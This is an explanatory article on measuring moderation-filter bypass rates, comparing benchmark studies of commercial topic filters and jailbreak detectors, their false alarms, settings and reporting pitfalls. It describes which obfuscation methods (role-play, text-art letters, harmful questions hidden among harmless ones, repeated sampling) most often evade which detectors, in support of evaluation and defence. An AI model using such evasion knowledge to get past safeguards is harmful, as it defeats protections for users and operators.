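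The two services also had different purposes. The researchers used OpenAI's text-moderation-007, an older model that scores text for harmful subjects, and a preview version of Microsoft's jailbreak detector, dated October 2023. The test set was mostly jailbreaks, so it isn't surprising that the jailbreak detector did better.

OpenAI's low figure also depends on the threshold. The researchers used the model's highest category score for each prompt as its attack score. A randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt about 90% of the time (an AUC of 0.905). The scores therefore separated attacks from harmless prompts much better than one would expect from the 7% figure, and a lower threshold would have caught more attacks but also flagged more harmless prompts.

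OpenAI's service caught 17% of the attacks in the larger set, which has 1,844 attacks and 9,543 harmless prompts. The published row for Microsoft's service must be a mistake. It is identical to the row for the smaller set, and a filter that missed 41% of the larger set's attacks couldn't have reached the listed accuracy of 98.3%. But Zizzo and colleagues also report that Microsoft's service caught 26.4% of the attacks in both sets combined. Subtracting the 220 it caught in the smaller set leaves about 366 of the 1,844, or 20%. Microsoft's large lead therefore nearly disappears on the larger set, which contains many plain harmful questions and machine-generated attacks.

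Granite Guardian, IBM's open classifier, detected more, catching 94% of the attacks in the smaller set, but it also flagged about 5% of the harmless prompts.

### Topic filters and jailbreak detectors

Because a topic filter looks for harmful subjects and a jailbreak detector for attempts to manipulate the model, the two should often disagree:

| Prompt | Topic filter | Jailbreak detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
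| A plain request for shoplifting advice | Flag | Pass |
| A role-play that frees the model from its rules, then asks for shoplifting advice | Flag | Flag |
| The same role-play, then a request for a pancake recipe | Pass | Flag |

A benchmark usually has only one correct answer per prompt. If that answer is "harmful", a jailbreak detector loses marks on the first and third prompts even when it works as intended. If it is "attack", a topic filter loses marks on the third. For example, the larger IBM set includes prompts from a game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. Most of these prompts have no harmful subject, but the benchmark counts each one that a topic filter lets through as a miss.

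*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tests the two jobs separately. It covers 33 systems, including general-purpose models prompted to act as filters, but leaves out Anthropic's classifiers, which customers can't use separately from Claude.

The test of the topic filters used 1,100 plainly worded harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. OpenAI's current model, omni-moderation, caught 74.1% of the harmful prompts and flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. Xin and colleagues measured a similar catch rate, 77%, on their own plain prompts. On a matching set of answers, omni-moderation caught 69.9% of the harmful ones and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The best systems caught about 95% of the harmful prompts, with almost no false alarms.

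Detection rates varied widely by subject. OpenAI's model caught 95% of the prompts about physical harm and 90% of those about cyberattacks, but only 46% of those about invading someone's privacy and 38% of those about scams and other manipulation. OpenAI has no separate category for either of the last two subjects.

Waibl and colleagues tested each specialised filter only on its main task, so OpenAI's model has no jailbreak score. They tested the jailbreak detectors on four collections of disguised prompts, three of which also contained harmless requests in jailbreak wording. They counted these requests as harmless, like the pancake request above.

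Lakera Guard, a commercial service, caught 95.3% of the harmful prompts with its default settings, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. In one collection it flagged 99% of the harmful prompts and 96% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The other four detectors in the comparison also flagged more than a quarter of the harmless prompts on average. Waibl and colleagues conclude that such systems respond to the form of an attack rather than to harmful intent.

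That design is reasonable for a developer who wants to stop every attempt to override the model's rules, even when the underlying request is as harmless as a recipe, but it is a serious problem for one who reads each flag as a sign of harm. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, was better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. When the researchers asked it whether each prompt was harmful, it caught 90.5% of the harmful prompts and flagged 15.9% of the harmless ones. It took 1.25 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.21 seconds for Lakera Guard.

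### Harm outside the services' categories

Some of the lowest published scores come from tests of harms that the services weren't designed to find. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and collected 68 conversations in which a deployed application had misbehaved. In one, Microsoft's chatbot Tay denied the Holocaust. The researchers, who work at the AI testing company Giskard, also wrote a corrected version of each conversation. They ran ten moderation systems and, for comparison, three general-purpose models on both sets.

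| System | Original conversations flagged | Corrected conversations flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI moderation | 8 of 68 (12%) | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 of 68 (10%) | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety with Prompt Shields | 33 of 68 (49%) | 1 of 68 (1%) |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 of 68 (43%) | 19 of 68 (28%) |
| Lakera | 38 of 68 (56%) | 33 of 68 (49%) |
| GPT-4o, given a list of hazards | 61 of 68 (90%) | 5 of 68 (7%) |

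The percentages in the last column differ from the published "FPR" figures because Le Jeune and colleagues divided false alarms by all the flags a system raised, not by the number of harmless conversations.

These results mostly concern ordinary failures, not obfuscation. Only 15% of the incidents involved deliberate abuse, and more than a third involved misinformation. A topic filter cannot detect that a chatbot has invented a refund policy. Perspective, which *ExpGuard* (2026) describes as scoring attributes like toxicity and insult, is even less suited to the task. GPT-4o had an advantage because its instructions listed the same hazard types used to classify the incidents.

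The method also affects the comparison. OpenAI's and Microsoft's services couldn't take a whole conversation, so the researchers checked each message separately and counted the conversation as flagged if any message was. In the corrected conversations, they ran these content filters only on the chatbot's messages, so the results exclude any false alarms on users' messages. They also paired Microsoft's service with a jailbreak detector, which OpenAI doesn't offer. They warn against treating the dataset as a quantitative benchmark because it has only 68 conversations.

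*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters on text that breaks written policies. The researchers extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 documents, including company codes of conduct, guidance from legal associations and the EU's AI Act. They used language models with little safety training to write examples that break each rule, then had those examples changed just enough to make safe counterparts. The table shows the share of rule-breaking text that each service flagged in five of the areas tested.

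| Area | OpenAI omni-moderation | Azure AI Content Safety | Bedrock Guardrails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social media messages | 15% | 13% | 28% |
| Finance | 9% | 0% | 53% |
| Law | 5% | 0.3% | 33% |
| Code generation | 0.1% | 0.1% | 37% |
| Cybersecurity | 47% | 2% | 80% |

Microsoft's four harm categories don't cover insider trading, forged court filings or malware, which helps explain its low scores on finance, law and cybersecurity. Bedrock's filters include one for misconduct, which may explain part of its lead. But Bedrock's figures are for only one of the configurations customers can choose. The main results also don't include false positive rates, so Bedrock may simply flag more of everything, including harmless text.

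These figures are not bypass rates for jailbreaks. Kang and colleagues ran a separate test in which they added manipulative text to the rule-breaking examples, but only on the five filters they considered most advanced, which included none of these three services.

### Safety, usefulness and delay

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that no filter can simultaneously minimise the harmful text it lets through, the loss of usefulness in answers, and the inconvenience to users from false alarms and delay. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing filter and included it in the comparison.

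The scores are weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages a filter's performance on harmful and harmless text, weighted by how common each is in the test set. The delays below come from the tests on attacks.

| Filter | Machine-written harmful prompts | Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Prompt injections | Harmless prompts on sensitive subjects | Harmless role-play and similar prompts | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
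| OpenAI moderation | 0.835 | 0.608 | 0.702 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.28 s |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.010 | 0.162 | 0.816 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.07 s |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 0.922 | 0.785 | 0.854 | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.20 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning first | 0.986 | 0.895 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.972 | 8.6 s |

A weighted F1 isn't a detection rate, since a filter that flags nothing still scores 0.45 on a test set that is 60% harmless. On a set of only harmless prompts, a filter that passes a share r of them scores F1 = 2r / (1 + r), so r = F1 / (2 − F1). Bedrock's 0.112 on the role-play prompts would mean that it passed about 6% of them and flagged the rest.

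These prompts ask the model to play a role, such as a travel guide or an interviewer. If the researchers switched on Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks, it may have flagged the prompts for their role-play wording. That would explain why Bedrock did so well on jailbreaks and so badly on harmless role-play, much as Lakera Guard did in the later benchmark.

Microsoft's scores have the opposite pattern. The service almost never raised a false alarm, but it scored close to zero on harmful prompts and fairly well on prompt injections. This would make sense if the researchers tested Microsoft's jailbreak detector and not its harm filters. It is also unclear whether the services received user queries or model answers, because the written procedure applies each filter to a model's answer, but the instructions for the models acting as filters refer to user queries.

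The results show a trade-off between products. Bedrock caught attacks but also blocked harmless prompts, Microsoft's service allowed harmless prompts but missed attacks, and Claude did well on both but took more than eight seconds. But a comparison of existing products can't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. Enkrypt's own filter weakens the argument that it is, since it scored at least 0.84 on every attack set and 0.86 on every harmless set, with the shortest delay of any commercial service. Kumar and colleagues chose the test data, so an independent test would be better evidence of the filter's quality.

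### Tests on disguised prompts

Only a few of the standalone tests use deliberately obfuscated prompts. Waibl and colleagues' own jailbreak set is the most useful because it rewrites harmful and harmless requests using the same 13 techniques, including encoding, translation into less common languages and role-play. Lakera Guard flagged 86% of the harmful prompts and 54% of the harmless ones.

Detection depended heavily on the obfuscation technique. When the letters of a request were drawn as pictures made of text characters, half of the 19 systems caught less than 12% of the harmful prompts. Only two caught more than half, and both also flagged most of the harmless prompts drawn the same way.

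Three open jailbreak detectors, PIGuard and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, caught less than 7% of prompts that hid a harmful question among harmless questions and answers. These prompts look ordinary, so a classifier that relies on strange wording or formatting has little to detect.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) tests OpenAI's service on ten kinds of jailbreak and reports detection rates from 0% (for two of them) to 64%, with a false positive rate of 2.2%. These rates appear to count flags on the model's answers as well as on the prompts, so the rates for prompts alone may be lower. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tests a subtler disguise, using medical questions whose wording conceals a harmful purpose. OpenAI's omni-moderation blocked 46% of the harmful questions in that benchmark, with almost no false positives.

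The disguised prompts behind that 46% cover different subjects from the plain prompts behind the 74%, so disguise may not account for all of the difference. A fair comparison needs the same requests in both forms, as in Xin and colleagues' test of encrypted prompts.

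## Why does the measured bypass rate depend on the moderation settings?

A bypass test measures a model together with whatever filters are running, so the result can change even when the prompts and the model stay the same. In this invented example, a tester sends the same 100 obfuscated prompts to the same model under four different moderation settings. For simplicity, the model always answers a given prompt the same way. With no filters, it refuses 55 prompts, misunderstands 15 and answers them harmlessly, and gives harmful answers to 30.

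| Settings | Prompts blocked | Answers blocked | Refusals delivered | Harmless answers delivered | Harmful answers delivered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filters off | 0 | 0 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Annotate only, medium threshold | 0 | 0 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Block, medium threshold | 20 | 10 | 45 | 13 | 12 |
| Block, strictest threshold, with jailbreak detection | 75 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

If a "bypass" means that the service blocked neither the prompt nor the answer, the bypass rate is 100% in the first two runs, 70% in the third and 18% in the fourth. If it means that a harmful answer reached the user, the rates are 30%, 30%, 12% and 2%. The tester could therefore accurately report a bypass rate as low as 2% or as high as 100%, depending on the run and the definition.

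When the filters are off, the 30% is the rate at which attacks succeed against the model alone, so it doesn't measure how well the filters work. Readers can easily mistake this figure for a filter bypass rate because several providers leave their general filters off by default.

The annotate-only run returns the same answers as the run without filters, along with the classifiers' labels. The classifiers flag 20 prompts, plus 10 answers to other prompts, so the pass rate is 70%, the same as when the service blocks at this threshold. The tester can also see how the model answered the 20 flagged prompts. If it gave harmful answers to 8 of them, a blocking run would not show this, because the model would never receive those prompts.

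### The settings that matter

The fourth run changes both the threshold and the jailbreak check. The tester would need two more runs, each changing only one of them, to find out which made the difference.

The bypass rate also depends on which harm categories are active. A stricter threshold blocks few additional prompts about harms that no active category covers, such as malware under Microsoft's four harm categories. If 40 of the 100 prompts asked for malware, a stricter threshold would probably still not block most of the 40, and the jailbreak check would have to catch them.

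Moderation may check only prompts, only answers, or both. Suppose that, at the medium threshold, the input filter blocks the prompts behind 8 of the model's 30 harmful answers. The output filter would catch 15 of the 30 if it saw them all, including 5 of those 8. With only the input filter, 22 harmful answers reach the user. With only the output filter, 15 do, and with both, 12 do. The filters overlap, so the tester can't find their combined effect by adding the results of separate tests.

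Streaming affects what counts as a blocked answer. If the service shows text before it finishes checking the answer, the user may already have seen part of some or all of the 10 answers that it blocks in the third run. Some harmful text then reaches the user for between 12% and 22% of prompts.

An agent can change the measured bypass rate too, because its guardrail replaces the model's. If the tester gives the model the strictest guardrail but sends the prompts through an agent with a medium one, 12 harmful answers get through instead of 2. The tester might then report 12% as the bypass rate for the strictest settings.

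The measured bypass rate can also depend on the customer's account. OpenAI screens requests for cybersecurity risk and may cut off a response with a message that directs the caller to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, ran its tests from an organisation that hadn't enrolled. An enrolled organisation might get different results with the same prompts and code.

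### Misleading names

In Microsoft Foundry, "Low" is the strictest of the three thresholds and "High" is the most lenient. Microsoft's 2026 overview mistakenly labels "Low" as "Least restrictive" and "High" as "Most restrictive".

The troubleshooting advice on the same page repeats the mistake, suggesting that a guardrail may be blocking legitimate content because its severity level is "set too restrictively (High blocking)". A customer who responds by switching from High to Low will block more legitimate content, and testers who trust the labels will choose the most lenient setting when they want the strictest. Microsoft's documentation from 2025 correctly called a filter that covers low, medium and high severity the "Strictest filtering configuration".

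"Low" is also a strict setting in Microsoft's documentation for AI models on Windows, but there the name refers to the severity of the content that the filter allows. At "low", the filter returns only content with a severity of 0 or 1, while the default, "medium", returns content with a severity of up to 3. On Amazon Bedrock, customers choose the strength of each filter, so a high setting there should be strict.

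The phrase "we set the filters to high", with no further detail, could therefore mean opposite things on different platforms. Describing what the setting does is safer. Microsoft, for example, explains that its default filters out medium- and high-severity content but not low-severity content.

### Blocks and refusals

In the third run of the example, 88 of the 100 prompts don't produce a harmful answer that reaches the user. The filter accounts for only 18 of these, because the model would have refused or misunderstood the other 70 anyway. The filter reduced the number of harmful answers reaching the user from 30 to 12, a 60% reduction.

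The opposite mistake is to count blocks as refusals. The model then seems to refuse 75 prompts in the third run, up from 55 with the filters off, so someone might conclude that it had become more cautious.

Even a study that isn't about bypasses may have to decide how to count blocked requests. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, asked seven language models whether posts from the social network Bluesky were rude, intolerant or threatening. They reached three of the models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and one through Google. The two companies' content filters flagged very different numbers of posts:

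| Model and provider | Rudeness test | Intolerance test | Threat test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, Microsoft | 136 | 130 | 255 |
| GPT-4o, Microsoft | 138 | 135 | 324 |
| Grok 4, Microsoft | 138 | 134 | 279 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This fits the companies' default settings, which leave Microsoft's general filters on and Google's off. The three Microsoft models received the same posts and instructions, so their different totals for threats suggest that the filters also varied in settings, version or behaviour.

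Chou and colleagues counted each flagged post as a "yes" from the model, reasoning that the filter and the model were meant to detect much the same thing. That makes sense for measuring how well the whole service detects harmful posts, but it means that GPT-4o's score on threats partly reflects Microsoft's filter. The researchers collected at least 520 posts that Bluesky's moderators had labelled as threats, so the filter could account for more than half of GPT-4o's correct answers on them. Counting the flagged posts as "no" would have made the model's score much worse, and leaving them out would probably have removed many of the clearest threats.

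*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) reports results both as a share of all requests and as a share of those that weren't blocked. The researchers sent each of five models 480 requests for sensitive biomedical information, disguised with academic, historical or role-play framing or broken into steps. OpenAI's service blocked 93 of the requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, and 103 of the model's answers contained detailed technical information. That is 21.5% of all requests, or 26.6% of the 387 that the service didn't block.

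The first figure describes the service as a user meets it, and the second describes the answers to requests that got past the block. Neither shows how the model would do without the filter. If the model had refused all 93 blocked requests, its rate would be 21.5%. If it had answered all of them in detail, its rate would be 41% (196 of 480). Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no blocks, gave detailed answers to 36.7% of requests, which falls between those two rates. OpenAI's service did better than Google's in this test, but the results can't show which model would do better without a filter.

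#### Telling them apart

Studies differ in whether they separate blocks by the service from refusals by the model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of cybersecurity agents, counts both "content_filter" results and apologies written by the model as refusals. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark that covers image generation, separates "system-level" refusals, where the service blocks the request, from "model-level" ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) makes a similar distinction and identifies provider blocks by signs such as OpenAI's message about having "limited access to this content for safety reasons" or Anthropic's "refusal" stop reason.

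*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) also reports this OpenAI message, but counts it as a refusal by GPT-5. The two studies could therefore report different refusal rates for the same responses.

A status code doesn't always show that a provider blocked a prompt. According to *Permission Denied*, the block message can arrive in an ordinary successful response. In 38 trials with Claude Opus 5, the response contained a notice that safety measures had flagged the message for a cybersecurity topic, and each of those trials ended there. Testers therefore have to save and read the response text as well as the status code.

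Some refusals aren't about safety. Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat the text of Wikipedia pages, and 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the length of the text as the reason. The stated reason may not be the real one, since GPT-4.1 repeated many longer pages. An automatic search for "I'm sorry" would count all of these refusals as safety refusals.

### The same test on a different day

Dai and colleagues repeated their test about every two weeks in the summer of 2025, using 3,121 pages on social issues. OpenAI's moderation endpoint stayed the same between public updates, but the refusal rates of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model changed, sometimes by a large amount and without announcement. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, though GPT-5's didn't increase. Each topic had only about ten pages, so this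 was a change of roughly four pages.

To see how much of this was chance, Dai and colleagues sent some prompts to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused one page about anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it hadn't refused that page in the regular tests. With only one run on each date, a model's inconsistency can therefore look like a change made by the provider. The researchers still concluded that refusals of pages about abortion had probably increased.

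These were encyclopedia articles, so the results don't show how often disguised harmful prompts would get through. But a bypass test has the same problem, and the provider may also change the filter or its default setting, as Google did with the Gemini API.

The tool that scores the answers can change too. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites earlier research in which Perspective's toxicity scores shifted enough between evaluation periods to change the ranking of models. Scoring saved answers from both periods with the same version of the tool avoids this problem.

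### Repeated attempts

A user who fails once can try again. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of bypassing moderation, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Two studies of the same service could therefore report bypass rates of 5% and 40% if one counts single attempts and the other counts a success when any of ten attempts works.

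Chouldechova and colleagues found an unequal comparison of two jailbreak methods in the research literature. One method's 89% success rate came from the best of 392 answers per prompt, while the other's 31% came from a single answer. They also sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of 160 harmful prompts without a jailbreak, with randomness set very high. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts but with a different judge. Much of the success attributed to jailbreaks may therefore come from trying many times.

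Repeated attempts to get past a filter often aren't independent. An input classifier usually returns the same result for the same text, so resending a blocked prompt unchanged rarely helps, though rewording it might.

The average success rate also doesn't show how the successes are spread across prompts. In the third run of the invented example, 12 of the 100 prompts produce a harmful answer that gets through. If the model always answers a given prompt the same way, the same 12 prompts succeed each time, and repeating all 100 ten times still gives 12%. Suppose instead that the model's answers vary, and each of the 80 prompts that pass the input filter has a 15% chance of success on each attempt. The average for one attempt is still 12%, but after ten attempts about 64 of the 100 prompts will have succeeded at least once.

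Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings that control randomness in Llama 2 models. The success rate for single attempts stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose with temperature. More randomness gave a small chance of success to many prompts that had almost none.

### When the judge resembles the filter

A filter can also look perfect because the tester judges the answers with a similar classifier. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan separated failures caused by a poor definition of harm from failures to enforce the definition. To test enforcement alone, they used an unambiguous definition, under which an answer is unsafe if it contains the word "purple". They defeated every defence they tried that relied on further training or on processing the prompt,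 whereas an output filter that searches for the word succeeds by definition.

They then applied the idea to a real benchmark, DecodingTrust, which counts an answer as toxic if Perspective scores it above 0.5. They also used Perspective as the output filter, replacing each answer it flagged as unsafe with a short apology. The filter reduced the measured toxicity of five models from between 32% and 92% to 0%. The models' scores on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, didn't change.

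Perspective was both the filter and the judge, so it missed the same toxic text in both roles, and this result doesn't show that the filter caught all of it. In the invented example, the output filter failed to flag the 12 harmful answers that reached the user in the third run. If the tester judged the answers with the same classifier at the same threshold, it would rate all 12 as harmless, and the measured end-to-end success would fall from 12% to 0%. Using two different classifiers with similar training data could cause a smaller error of the same kind.

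A filter with a perfect benchmark score may still reject too many harmless answers to be usable. Kim and colleagues also used the classifier that judges answers in another benchmark, HarmBench, as a filter, and it rejected 64.3% of a Llama 2 model's answers to ordinary reading questions from SQuAD.

An independent judge can still distort a comparison. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a study should expect to measure is

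TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. A filter could cause such a difference by cutting answers short or replacing them with standard messages. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) similarly found that the choice of judge can change a study's conclusions about jailbreak success.

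### What a study has to report

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) couldn't reproduce some published attack success rates when they built their own test. One reason was that studies define success differently. Some require only that the model doesn't explicitly refuse, others that it makes a real attempt to answer, and others that the answer fulfils the harmful purpose. The models and test settings also differed. They also lost two of the ten models they had selected because the company hosting them changed what it offered.

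The benchmark can test a bare model or a service with filters around it. The filtered service is expected to be more resistant, so a report has to say which one it tested. The benchmark also sends each harmful request in both plain and disguised form. Across eight openly available models, 11.08% of the answers to plain prompts were unsafe, compared with 18.65% of the answers to disguised ones. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised prompts, possibly because they reacted to the disguise or didn't understand the request.

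For a bypass rate to be comparable with others, a study should report:

- the provider, platform, exact model version and dates, and whether the account has special approval
- the active filter categories, what each threshold flags, whether the filters check prompts, answers or both, and whether they block or annotate
- the streaming mode, and any agent guardrail or other setting that overrides the model's filters
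- the number of blocked prompts, blocked answers, refusals, harmless answers, harmful answers and failed checks
- the number of attempts per prompt, whether the wording changed between them, and the randomness settings
- the definition of success, the judge and its error rates for each system, and any relation between the judge and the filter
- results for the same prompts with the filters off or only annotating, for the plain versions of the prompts, and for harmless prompts in the same disguises

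A study should also describe its choice of prompts. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (*CorrectGuard*, 2026) ran three open classifiers on 13 public datasets of harmful content, jailbreaks and related attacks. On average, the classifiers missed 46% to 59% of the items they should have flagged. Faulkner and colleagues warn that performance can differ so much between datasets that a benchmark may poorly predict how well a filter will work in real use.

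Some of these details could help attackers. Maple and colleagues withhold their exact prompts and attack methods, but keep the configurations, timestamps, answers and scores for authorised reviewers. The moderation settings and the count of each outcome reveal much less, so researchers can usually publish them even when they withhold the prompts.

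## What do the strictest settings catch, and what do they block by mistake?

At their strictest settings, the input filters on three large cloud platforms blocked 53%, 91% and 92% of a set of jailbreak prompts in early 2025. They also blocked 0.1%, 0.6% and 13.1% of a set of harmless prompts. The platform that blocked 13.1% of the harmless prompts caught only two more jailbreaks than the next best platform.

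Unit 42 ran this test and didn't name the platforms. Its parent company sells AI security products, so it has some interest in showing that built-in filters fall short. It finished testing before March 10, 2025, and the providers may have updated their filters since. The figures are for the strictest settings, not the default ones.

### The prompts

Unit 42 used the same language model on all three platforms, so differences in the results should come from the filters. It turned on every filter for harmful content and prompt attacks but left out checks for factual accuracy.

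The 1,000 harmless prompts came mainly from four datasets that cover general knowledge, mathematics, Python code and image descriptions. Some contained words that can look alarming out of context, as in a question about the history of the War on Drugs.

Unit 42 got its 123 jailbreak prompts by starting with 300 prompts from a public benchmark and keeping those that people had judged to be successful jailbreaks. The 300 are probably the 200 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts that *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) uses to test automatic judges. For half of the 200 jailbreaks, a language model reworded the request until it worked, and the other half contain machine-generated strings of text. None of these methods encodes the request.

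Chao and colleagues developed 160 of the 200 jailbreaks against Vicuna, an early open model, and the rest against other open models. A prompt that "had worked before" had therefore probably worked on a much weaker model. This would explain why the model in Unit 42's test refused 109 of the 123 without help from any filter.

### How many jailbreaks the input filters caught

The ranges in the table are 95% Wilson confidence intervals. They show roughly how much each percentage could vary with a different sample of similar prompts.

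| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks blocked, of 123 | 65 (53%) | 112 (91%) | 114 (92%) |
| Confidence interval | 44–61% | 85–95% | 87–96% |
| Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | 6 (0.6%) | 131 (13.1%) |
| Confidence interval | 0.02–0.6% | 0.3–1.3% | 11–15% |

Platforms 2 and 3 missed 11 and 9 jailbreaks, which is too small a difference to rank them. Both received the same prompts, so only the prompts on which they disagreed can show which one catches more. In the best case for Platform 3, Platform 2 missed the same nine prompts and two more. If the platforms were equally good, two disagreements would still favor the same platform half the time. The difference in false alarms, 6 against 131, is far too large to be due to chance.

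Platform 1 clearly caught fewer jailbreaks than the other platforms, but Unit 42's figures for it don't add up. Unit 42 reports that it blocked 65 prompts and missed 51, which leaves seven unaccounted for. If the number missed is correct, Platform 1 blocked 72 prompts, or 59%, which is still far below the other platforms' rates.

Most of the missed prompts used role-play: 42 of 51 on Platform 1, 10 of 11 on Platform 2 and 7 of 9 on Platform 3. The rest were indirect requests, except for two stories on Platform 1. We can therefore learn a lot from the test about fictional and indirect framing, but almost nothing about ciphers, which even a strict threshold may miss.

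It is also weak evidence about attackers who adapt. Chao and colleagues point out that jailbreaks developed against an undefended model show only the minimum an attacker could achieve against a defended one. The 91% and 92% figures are therefore best read as results against people who reuse old prompts.

### Why mathematics and code set off the filters

Of Platform 3's 131 false alarms, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were code reviews. Six were general knowledge questions and five concerned images. All seven false alarms on the other two platforms were code reviews.

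Unit 42 suspects that the filters misclassified keywords or formatting in ordinary code as signs of an attack. One blocked example was a Python script that plots complex data in two or three dimensions. Unit 42 doesn't explain the mathematics results, but a prompt-attack filter may have misclassified dense notation as encoded text. Every filter was on, and Unit 42 doesn't report which one blocked each prompt, so it is unclear whether changing a single setting would have solved the problem.

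The 13.1% figure depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Unit 42 doesn't say how many prompts came from each dataset, but if there were 250 of each kind, Platform 3 blocked 38% of the mathematics questions, 10% of the code reviews and about 2% of everything else. At those rates, a mathematics tutor built on Platform 3 would be close to unusable, though a museum guide might rarely have a problem.

Platform 3's rate is close to the 14% that o3 flagged in the test by Xin and colleagues, even though Unit 42's harmless prompts were much more ordinary.

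Filters don't have to block mathematics and code. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests a research classifier that let through every prompt in one set of coding tasks and one set of school mathematics problems. The school problems contain much less notation than university mathematics, so they were an easier test. The classifier wrongly flagged 3% to 6% of a set of general instructions, depending on the model it was built on.

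Unit 42's harmless prompts don't appear to include role-play, so its false positive rates could understate how often the filters would block harmless prompts in some applications. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that Amazon's filter, in the configuration they tested, blocked most harmless role-play prompts.

Filters can also make mistakes at less strict settings. In a code sample from Google, a user asks for disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe, and the developer instructs the model to be as mean as possible. At its strictest threshold, the filter blocks the answer as harassment. But it rates the answer medium for both probability and severity, so the medium threshold would have blocked it too. Varshney, answering another customer for Microsoft in December 2025, acknowledged that the company's medium default can block legitimate prompts, especially ones with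 personal information.

### Why the output filters caught so little

Unit 42 reports that the output filters blocked two jailbreak answers on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. Because the model refused so often, these counts don't give the filters' miss rates.

A separate breakdown, for the run with the input filters off, is more useful:

| Outcome for the 123 jailbreaks | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
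| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model refused | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| The output filter blocked the answer | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| A harmful answer reached the user | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Platform 1's output filter caught 64% of the 14 harmful answers, Platform 2's caught 93% and Platform 3's caught 57%. With only 14 answers, these rates are very uncertain. The confidence interval is 69–99% for Platform 2 and 33–79% for Platform 3.

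Unit 42 attributes both sets of counts to a run without input filters, but they can't both come from the same run. The counts of two, one and zero are more likely to be answers to prompts that got past an active input filter.

The breakdown also shows that much of the protection came from the model. The output filters account for only 7% to 11% of the prompts stopped in this run. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) argue in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that studies should always count a filter's blocks and the model's refusals separately.

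On every platform, the output filter blocked at most two answers to the 1,000 harmless prompts. On Platform 3, the input filter alone prevented all the harmful answers but blocked 131 harmless prompts. The output filter alone let six harmful answers through but blocked nothing harmless. On Platform 2, the input filter also prevented all the harmful answers, and it blocked only six harmless prompts.

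### What happens when harmful requests are rare

In Unit 42's test, about one prompt in nine was a jailbreak. Harmful requests are probably much rarer in ordinary use. Their share of all requests, called the base rate, strongly affects what fraction of blocked requests are harmless at a given false positive rate.

Suppose that the filters do as well on real traffic as they did in the test, and that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. A million requests would then include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones.

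| Per million requests | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests caught | 530 | 910 | 920 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 1,000 | about 6,000 | about 130,900 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 35% | 13% | 0.7% |

On Platform 3, the filter would block about 142 harmless requests for each harmful one. On Platform 2, it would block about seven.

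The last row is the filter's precision. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

When b is small, f matters much more than a small improvement in d. Going from Platform 2 to Platform 3 catches 10 more harmful requests, a difference that could be due to chance, and blocks about 124,900 more harmless ones.

The rate of 1 harmful request in 1,000 is an assumption. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, precision would rise to about 61% on Platform 2 and 7% on Platform 3. At 1 in 10,000, it would fall to 1.5% and 0.07%. The rate for a single subject can be lower than 1 in 1,000. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of the prompts they sampled.

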